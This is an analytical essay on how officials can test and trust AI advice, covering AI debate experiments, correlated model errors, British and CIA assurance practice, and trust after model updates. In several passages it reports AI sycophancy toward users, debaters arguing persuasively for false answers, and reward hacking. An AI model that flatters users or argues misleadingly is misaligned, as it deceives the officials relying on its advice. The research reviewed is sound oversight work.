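AI could have helped more with the Iraq estimate. The committee's staff spent a year comparing the estimate with the underlying intelligence, beginning with about 15,000 pages. A current AI system could have made a first comparison in hours, well before Congress voted. It might have found the fabrication warning about the defector and noticed that no report described drones for biological attacks. It would have made some mistakes, but a person could have checked each finding by opening the relevant report.

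An AI system working from the same files would still have offered only a second opinion, as would AI critics or debaters without evidence of their own. It could not have questioned Curveball, and it would not have helped a legislator who read only an AI summary that left out the dissents. But staff could have asked it which observation would do most to confirm or refute each key judgement, and who could make that observation. For the mobile factories, a useful answer would have been to send inspectors to the sites Curveball had named.

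## Second opinions from other AI systems

In 2002, legislators who doubted the Iraq estimate depended on a few agencies having written dissents. An official with several AI systems can now get a dissent in minutes. The best-studied method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models each argue for one of two possible answers to a question. They write their opening arguments at the same time, read each other's and reply, usually for three rounds. A less informed judge then reads the exchange and picks an answer. The method assumes that, between equally capable models, a falsehood is harder to defend than to expose.

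Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this judge's position. In most experiments, though, researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so it is much less reliable than a system an office would choose to use.

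### The 2024 experiments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Each exchange ran to at most 900 words, and a program marked quotations that matched the story exactly. People chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after an exchange with a single AI adviser and 60% with no help. The result after a debate was close to the score of at least 89% that Khan and colleagues expected from people who had read the whole story.

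The judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, or a little more than nine minutes each. They were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, so a busy official would lose little by reading a finished transcript. Pooling several people's judgements, each based on a separate debate on the same question, raised accuracy to 95–98%.

When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. When they chose wrongly after hearing a single adviser, it was usually because they hadn't extracted the passage that would have disproved the adviser's case. An official questioning one AI system has the same difficulty, because she doesn't know what it has left out.

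*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and images. The judges were language models, so the results include no timings for human judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On other questions the gain was small or absent, and judges who could read the article themselves did best. Kenton and colleagues also describe earlier tests on the same collection of stories, in which neither short debates between people nor debates between GPT-4 models significantly helped judges.

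### Contested claims and unfamiliar technology

Later experiments tested debate on people who started with strong or mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judge whether specific claims about the disease were true, in tasks that took about 11 minutes each. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known technologies and hid no text from the judges. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the technology.

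| Experiment and judges | Right answers before and after a single adviser | Right answers before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people ("before" is a no-help score on different questions) | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, language models | 48%, 54% | 48%, 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |
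| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4%, 76.6% | 85.3%, 78.9% |

Debate helped people in all three experiments, but in the newest one they were still wrong more than 40% of the time afterwards. That is far too often for a minister to recall a drug based on a debate alone. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges' confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. The single-adviser score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

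Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An office that saves staff time by having a cheap model judge the debates could get worse answers than it would without a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another agreed or disagreed with it. Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable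 difference. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, and Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found that debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. In those earlier tests, judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong.

### Why a hidden text favours debate

In a debate over a question about a story, the story contains the answer. Each debater can quote the decisive passage and a program can confirm that the quotation is genuine, so the judge learns something she didn't know. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate when they saw only arguments than when they also saw quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations.

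An AI debater could help with some crisis questions. A minister with only an afternoon can't read the records of four hundred hospitals, but a debater could find the three patients who died without receiving heparin from the suspect factory. Her aides could then ring the hospitals to check.

Debate may help less with a question such as what a foreign president will do next week, because the file doesn't contain the answer and both debaters can quote it accurately in support of opposite conclusions. The right answer may also be one that neither debater has to defend, such as a limited blockade when the question was whether troops would land. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models through debate, cautions that its results on mathematical questions may not carry over to value judgements and ambiguous questions. It also found that models learn to point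 out mistakes much more easily than they learn to convince a judge of the right answer. A debate about strategy might therefore show an official flaws in both arguments without helping them decide which to believe.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models arguing for false claims were as persuasive to people with low confidence as models arguing for true ones. False arguments did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Officials mostly seek advice on questions they are unsure about, so true arguments may have little advantage with them.

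### Fewer wrong answers accepted, more right ones rejected

A second opinion can reduce overreliance on an AI system by making people trust its advice less, whether that advice is right or wrong. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* by asking people to label film reviews as positive or negative. An AI system advised them and was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI's wrong advice less often but rejected its right advice more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer and felt more confident when they were right. In a further experiment, it made little difference whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from a person or from another AI system.

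The arithmetic explains why the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the first adviser is right with probability p, and a critic lowers people's acceptance of wrong advice by a percentage points and of right advice by b. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only if a/b exceeds p/(1 − p). With an adviser that is right 75% of the time, as with the film reviews, a must be more than three times b. With one that is right 90% of the time, it must be more than nine times b. So the better the first system is, the more discriminating its critic has to be. The requirement is looser when wrong advice is especially harmful. If following it does three times as much harm as following right advice does good, a critic of the 90% system is worthwhile once a is more than three times b.

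Debate seems to help judges tell right answers from wrong ones better than a second opinion alone does. In the COVID-19 experiment, between 12% and 20% of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after a debate, depending on how confident they had been. After hearing from a single adviser, 27% to 41% did. Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often either way. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, in the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

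The COVID-19 comparison overstates the advantage of debate because its single adviser was wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the adviser chose its own side, and on most tasks it chose the right one more than 80% of the time. Judges in that version noticed wrong answers much more often with debate but accepted right ones a little less often, and overall they were no more accurate than with the single adviser. Debate is therefore better suited to decisions where following wrong advice could be disastrous, such as boarding a ship, than to routine ones where rejecting right advice would do about as much harm.

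People may reject less of an AI's correct advice if they get a second opinion only when they ask for one. In a third experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did relied less on the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may also differ from those who don't, so the result needs confirming.

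An AI devil's advocate, a model instructed to argue against whatever a group prefers, may also help in a hierarchy where a junior analyst might otherwise stay silent. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant with a minority view said the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another saw no point in the extra effort if the decision would be the same anyway. These are participants' impressions and don't show whether decisions improved.

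### When two advisers make the same mistake

By Goldman's reasoning, agreement between two AI systems is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and their shared answer is wrong in about 1.2% of those (1/82).

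Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both are wrong rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%, and the chance that both are right rises to 85.5%. When they agree, they are wrong 5.5/91 of the time, or 6%. In general, if each adviser has error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

(e² + ρe(1 − e)) / (1 − 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)).

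| Correlation between errors | How often the advisers disagree | How often an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

Advisers with highly correlated errors look more impressive because they rarely disagree. The second adviser disagrees with 90% of the first one's mistakes when their errors are independent, but with only 45% when the correlation is 0.5.

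A correlated second opinion can still help. In the heparin case, suppose a second system is also right 80% of the time and the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Out of 100 alarms from the first system, the second agrees with 72 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If the minister recalls the drug only when both systems agree, she spares a net 0.72 × 100 − 0.12 × 300 = 36 patients on average, compared with 20 if she acts on the first system alone. Waiting six hours for the laboratory spares about 35. If the correlation is 0.8, though, recalling only when both agree spares about 26.

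*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured shared mistakes across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The two best systems an office can buy may therefore be among the least independent of each other.

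Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. On the first set of questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. On the second set, the difference was about seven points, with a further eight points for models that shared a basic design.

These agreement rates are different from the correlation in the worked example. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong systems always give the same answer, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong. A ministry can measure this by asking both systems 200 old questions with known answers. Suppose each system is wrong 10% of the time. Both should then be wrong on about two of the questions if their errors are independent, and on about 11 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

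Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote may account for part of that gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

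A model that reconciles other models' answers can similarly miss their mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model is more likely to adopt another's mistake when it would have made a similar one itself. Kim and colleagues also found that models overrated the accuracy of weaker models when grading their answers.

### Critics that defer to the user

Language models often lean towards what the user evidently wants, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The models that adopted a professor's answer from a hint behaved similarly. A model with this tendency is least useful as a critic when the official consulting it has already made her preference clear.

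Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the plans an office prepares are sound, and that a neutral critic approves 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. A plan it approves is then 93% likely to be sound. If the critic has read in an email that the minister favours the plan, and now approves 80% of the unsound ones, its approval raises the probability from 80% to only 83%. Staff should therefore remove the office's preference from the file, along with the name of whoever wrote the analysis.

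Ordering the critic to disagree doesn't fully solve this. A devil's advocate objects to good and bad plans alike, so by Goldman's reasoning its objecting is no evidence that a plan is bad. Only the content of the objection matters, and somebody has to check it, since critics sometimes invent problems. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment was free to agree, so its disagreement was informative.

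Models can also be poor at defending an answer they think is wrong. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who couldn't program judged debates about code. The researchers dropped it after two pilots, chiefly because the models would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Khan and colleagues repeatedly had to revise their instructions because debaters kept conceding, and those on the wrong side conceded far more often. Concessions spoil an experiment because they give away the answer, but an official wants the answer, so she should let the debaters concede. When neither model knows which side is right, she can expect both to argue confidently instead.

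Models also change their answers to match other models. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, or 54% of the time if the panel had to reach consensus. Copies with the right answer switched more often than copies with the wrong one. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, those with the wrong answer switched more often, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

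### A procedure for a few hours

Suppose the minister in the heparin case has six hours. At a rough estimate, the procedure below would take a little over two of them, leaving the rest for checking by hand.

| Step | Time | What experiments have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Write down one yes-or-no question and what would count as a yes | 15 minutes | The debate experiments all began from a set question or problem, but did not test whether this helps |
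| Put it separately to systems from different developers, without stating a preference | 15 minutes | Mixed panels of AI judges did better than copies of one model (Carro and colleagues) |
| Give one of the systems separate data | 1 hour | Not tested in these experiments |
| Ask another system for one critique of the main analysis, leaving it free to agree | 10 minutes | It helped AI judges on some coding and logic problems (Elasky and colleagues) |
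| Have three aides record an answer and their confidence, read the arguments and answer again | 30 minutes | Pooled human judgements did well (Khan and colleagues; Carro and colleagues) |
| Check the claims on which the systems or the aides disagree | The remaining time | Not tested under a deadline |

Staff need to settle the wording of the question before anyone sees an answer, or they may reword it until the systems agree. They can use a yes-or-no question such as "Is heparin from this factory contaminated?" but not an open-ended one such as "What should we do about the deaths?" Since a yes-or-no question can leave out a third possibility, each system should also name the most likely other cause of the deaths.

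Giving the second system separate data is the least tested step and probably the most valuable. If the first system has the hospital records, the second could have the factory's production logs and complaints from dialysis clinics abroad, which would make it closer to a second source, like the satellites and radars in 1979. The second system may be less accurate with this thinner material, but independent errors can more than make up for that. If the first system is wrong 10% of the time and the second 20%, and their errors are independent, they are wrong 2.7% of the time when they agree. Two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time on the same data, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, are wrong 6% of the time when they agree. The drawback for the minister is that the systems with separate data would disagree more often, in 26% of cases instead of 9%.

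The aides should vote without discussing the question first. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, the highest of any human method. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. It also takes time the aides could spend phoning hospitals.

None of these experiments tested the steps together, or on a crisis staff with a decision to make. The health ministry could run such a test with its archive of past clusters of deaths, giving half its teams the full procedure and the other half one system and the same number of hours. It should count the good analyses each group rejected as well as the bad ones it caught. The teams with one system would have two more hours for checking by hand, which might be a better use of the time than getting second opinions.

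## Assurance before the crisis in a study of British national security officials

A government can finish assurance months before a crisis starts, whereas second opinions use up part of the deadline. In 2023 the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Both bodies wanted to know what senior officials would need before they acted on intelligence that AI had helped to produce.

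*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also draws on a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies talked through an imagined crisis concerning election security. They received invented output from a fictional but technically plausible AI system that sorted material into categories.

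### What the sixteen officials wanted

The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much harder than officials usually question other sources. All were uneasy about models whose workings nobody can interpret and asked for confirmation from material that people could follow. A minority wanted to know how developers had trained and evaluated the model, and how it had performed before. Those who understood the technology led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

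That remark suggests how a government could fail to use good analysis without anyone deciding to reject it. An official who feels unqualified to judge an AI assessment may ignore it, or defer to the colleague who knows most about machine learning but may know little about elections.

The exercise measured what officials said they would trust. Hughes and colleagues report no scores for the decisions, so it is unclear whether the officials' caution would have led to better ones. They also warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The sixteen officials also influenced each other by talking in one group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than sixteen separate answers.

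The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. In an election, for example, they might believe a system that found 400 accounts posting the same message within an hour, but not its conclusion that a foreign government had ordered the posts. They thought AI could usefully prompt an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on its output alone.

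This is a sensible starting point, because people can often check an event against another record, but seldom a cause. But it would have given little protection against the false report on the Chinese ship, which made a plain factual claim about the cargo. Officials would do better to ask whether anyone has another way to observe the thing claimed.

The officials were also more willing to trust AI when sources that didn't involve AI agreed with it. Requiring such agreement for every decision would have serious drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues point out that corroborating AI output by hand can use up the time AI saved. They also argue that analysts who refuse to use AI may miss patterns that no person could find in so much data. Some of those patterns may have no other source to confirm them, so a strict rule would discard the findings for which AI is most useful.

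### Accreditation, technical detail and briefings

The study's most ambitious recommendation is a formal accreditation programme. A central scheme would confirm that a system met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its developers had recorded its known biases. Each organisation would then test the system on its own problem, using a process the scheme had also accredited. This second step is essential because a model may suit only one narrow use. A chatbot could pass the central tests and still be bad at inferring a ship's cargo from its manifest.

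Accreditation can change what a minister should do, as the heparin example shows. Suppose half the systems on the market are right about contaminations 90% of the time and the other half 70%. A minister who can't tell which kind she has should put p, the chance that an alarm is right, at 0.8. Now suppose accreditation passes 90% of the better systems and 20% of the worse ones. An accredited system has an 82% chance of being one of the better ones, which raises p to about 0.86. The longest delay worth accepting then falls from 10 hours to 5.9, so the laboratory's six-hour test takes slightly too long to be worth waiting for. If the system failed accreditation, p is about 0.72, below the 0.75 at which acting without a check becomes worthwhile, so she should wait for the test.

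Hughes and colleagues also recommend presenting technical detail in layers. Any official should be able to read the assessment, and those who want more could ask for an annex on the system's performance and limits. Analysts would reduce many technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine these into a single confidence rating. That rating would help determine the wording of the final assessment.

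A single rating suits a hurried reader, but like an overall track record, it can hide poor performance on one kind of task. Analysts could avoid this by rating the system only on the kind of task they are using it for.

The third main proposal is a short, optional expert briefing just before a high-stakes meeting. One official in the exercise said they could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". The briefings would draw on the government's network of chief scientific advisers. A briefing need not delay the decision if it is held while officials wait for other evidence, such as the heparin test. But the busiest people are likely to skip an optional meeting, and 15 minutes is too short to teach anyone statistics. The study cites evidence to the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms and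 data. Officials therefore need general training earlier, which the study also recommends. The briefing can then cover how often the system has been right on similar questions and what data it lacked this time.

The other recommendations are to assess what training analysts need and to write guidance on AI use. The guidance would include standard wording for AI's limitations and a rule for when to tell readers that analysts used it. Participants generally thought that most final reports need little more than a statement that AI was involved, because the analyst remains responsible for accounting for its errors. This depends heavily on the analyst having accounted for them, and the analyst behind the Chinese ship report had not.

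### What Britain has adopted since

When the study came out in April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" it, according to the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. Public documents since then show little sign of the recommended guidance. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), which set the rules for British intelligence assessment, don't mention AI. They require analysts to record the methods they use, but let them decide whether to mention those methods in the report. An analyst could therefore follow the standards without telling a minister that AI had produced the main finding.

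The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines terms such as "highly likely" (about 80% to 90%) and three levels of analytical confidence, but has no wording for the limits of an AI model. The government's skills framework for analysts, *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, calls for experts to use "emerging technologies" but lists no skills specific to AI. The agencies may have internal guidance that goes further.

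They have done more on testing. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), Karner, Knack and colleagues held 15 interviews with officials and companies in autumn 2025. One interviewee thought the national security agencies generally did assurance well, mostly with their own staff. GCHQ has released Bailo, a system that stores models with "model cards", which are standard records of each model's purpose and how it works. Each card goes through a technical review and then a policy review. This resembles part of the 2024 study's recommendations, though it is unclear whether the study prompted it.

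Karner and colleagues found that Britain still had no independent body with authority to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security. The armed forces were further behind than the intelligence agencies. The forces had appointed senior officers responsible for AI and begun asking suppliers to test models competitively, but interviewees described their assurance as immature. One said colleagues saw it as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

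### The CIA's first AI-written report

The CIA has moved faster. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) stressed that the agency's chatbot OSIRIS, which summarises publicly available material, did not produce analytic products. But in a speech on 9 April 2026, deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*.

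It is unclear how much people contributed to the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, while Defense One's account of the speech mentions only that AI generated it. Neither gives the report's subject or states whether anyone checked it before it went out. Without these details, readers can't judge whether the CIA took a serious risk, since a summary of foreign news differs greatly from an assessment of a nuclear programme.

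Ellis said the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. Semafor reported that this would happen within two years. The coworkers would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that they would help verify findings, while people would keep making the important decisions. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

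Comparing drafts with standards is a good use of AI because it is quick and an analyst can easily confirm the result. Software can detect that a draft gives no probability or doesn't describe a source's credibility. But as with Directive 203, a report can meet every standard and still be wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments undue weight. An AI coworker that improves only a draft's form could add to this danger. An AI coworker that opened the original reports and looked for each claim would be far more useful.

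CIA director John Ratcliffe defends the agency's pace. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." No approach is risk-free, but accreditation gives officials a rough estimate of the risk. Without some such estimate, the CIA would find it hard to know when to correct its course. Neither country has published figures on how accurate its AI-assisted intelligence is, so it is unclear which approach has worked better.

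### What officials can trust in advance

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation of leaders' own senses and interpretation. When leaders delegate to AI, it is less obvious what they should trust than when they delegate to people, because a supplier can replace the model overnight without changing the name on the screen.

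| What officials trust | What could justify the trust | When they should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A model version | Test results for that version | After an update or a change of supplier |
| A task | Scored answers to similar questions | When the question is of a new kind |
| A data source | Checks of how accurate and recent its records are | When records go stale or an adversary may have planted some |
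| The people who tested the system | Their independence, and how systems they approved later performed | When they miss a serious fault or stand to gain from approval |

Trust in one of these does not make up for a lack of trust in another. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O’Neill, 2022), a paper on military command, uses a slightly different list that includes the data, the process and the organisation around the system. It treats overall trust as the product of trust in each item, so overall trust is zero if trust in any one item is zero. Reliability works in a similar way. If a model is right 95% of the time on sound data, and the data is sound in 80% of cases, the model will give a right answer based on sound data in only 76% of cases.

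People who know and trust a system's developers often trust the system too. Balis and O'Neill give an example that did not involve AI. When the French army introduced machines for packing parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army helped to restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random. The supervisor had a strong reason to get the packing right, and couldn't prepare one good parachute for the occasion. Few people who test AI for a government would suffer so directly from its failures, but they can still draw test questions at random from the ministry's own files on the day of the test.

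This kind of trust weakens as a system spreads to people who have never met its developers. It also doesn't show users which questions the system gets wrong, and they mostly learn that from experience.

### When a better model makes the team worse

An update can make staff's experience with an AI system misleading. Suppose a ministry asks its system about 100 clusters of illness, 80 in hospitals and 20 in dialysis clinics. The system gets 95% of the hospital clusters and 50% of the clinic clusters right, or 86% overall. Staff have learned to distrust it on clinics, so they check all 20 of those by hand and correct the mistakes. That leaves four hospital errors, so the ministry is right about 96 of the 100 clusters.

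The supplier then releases a version that gets 90% of the hospital cases and 95% of the clinic cases right, or 91% overall. Staff still check only the clinic cases, so eight hospital errors now get through and the ministry is right in 92 cases, even though the system has improved by five percentage points. If staff learned the new pattern and checked 20 hospital cases instead, seven errors would still remain on average, because the new version's mistakes are harder to predict.

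Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments published in 2019 that an update could make an AI system more accurate but the people working with it less accurate. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. On three high-stakes tasks, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. Developers could improve compatibility by penalising new errors during training, though this sometimes made the system less accurate.

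A ministry can test both versions on its archive of old questions and give staff a list of those that only the new version gets wrong. It can also refuse updates during a crisis unless they fix a dangerous fault. But a model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the world changes after its training data is collected. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which this happened to 91% of the models tested. Accreditation should therefore expire after a set period as well as after an update. The CIA will face the problem often if it follows through on Ellis's plan to use several suppliers, since the trust analysts have built up in one company's model shouldn't pass automatically to another's.

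### Goldhaber's case for trusted advisers

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that trust built in advance could help humanity through one of its most dangerous moments, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems design ever more capable successors and progress accelerates sharply. For this to work, people must turn to AI advisers they trust, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth, and they must share enough of those methods for people and other advisers to trust their reasoning. If an intelligence explosion really would be dangerous, such advisers would recommend avoiding it, and people could coordinate around the advice.

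Goldhaber sketches two ways this might happen. In one, nearly everyone in the world has a good adviser and learns that most others have reached the same conclusion, which creates overwhelming public pressure to stop the race. In the other, governments use advisers to understand a stand-off in which each is tempted to sabotage its rivals' AI systems. Because every government knows that the others are getting similar advice, each has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and they can find an agreement that benefits them all. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the advisers to favour a particular policy, since this would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

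Shared advice could help rivals coordinate, but the shared methods that make coordination easier also make the advisers more likely to err in the same way. If they all underestimate the danger, the governments will agree on a mistaken assessment. Rivals could reduce this risk by testing one another's advisers, though they would have to reveal some of their test questions.

Goldhaber assumes that AI advisers will produce good answers, but accepts that it may be too hard to confirm that their advice is wise. He also worries that advisers might flatter their users or reflect the interests of the companies that build them, and that developers may make AI more capable faster than they can make it trustworthy. These doubts concern his second condition, that the advisers deserve the trust placed in them. It will be the hardest condition to meet, because people can come to trust a system without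 any evidence that it is reliable.

Balis and O'Neill observe that users naturally come to trust a technology as they become familiar with it, as long as their experience is good, even if they don't understand it. Armed forces rarely carry out their main task, so they have few chances to gain the most relevant experience. A staff might come to trust an AI system by using it every day to summarise reports, and then still trust it in a crisis when deciding whether to fire. In the mammogram experiment, the wrong ratings that misled so many radiologists came after ten correct ones.

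Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as they become more comfortable with AI, and suggest that briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But comfort is a poor reason to stop the briefings. Suppose officials act on 60% of correct heparin alarms and 40% of wrong ones, and friendly training sessions raise these figures to 85% and 65%. The officials would trust the system more but be no better at telling correct alarms from wrong ones.

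| System | Patients spared per alarm before training | Patients spared per alarm after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 24 | 29 |
| Right 70% of the time | 6 | 1 |

The extra trust helps only if the system is right more than 75% of the time, the same threshold as for acting without a check. A ministry that encourages its staff to trust an AI system before testing it therefore risks making their decisions worse, because it doesn't yet know whether the system is that accurate.
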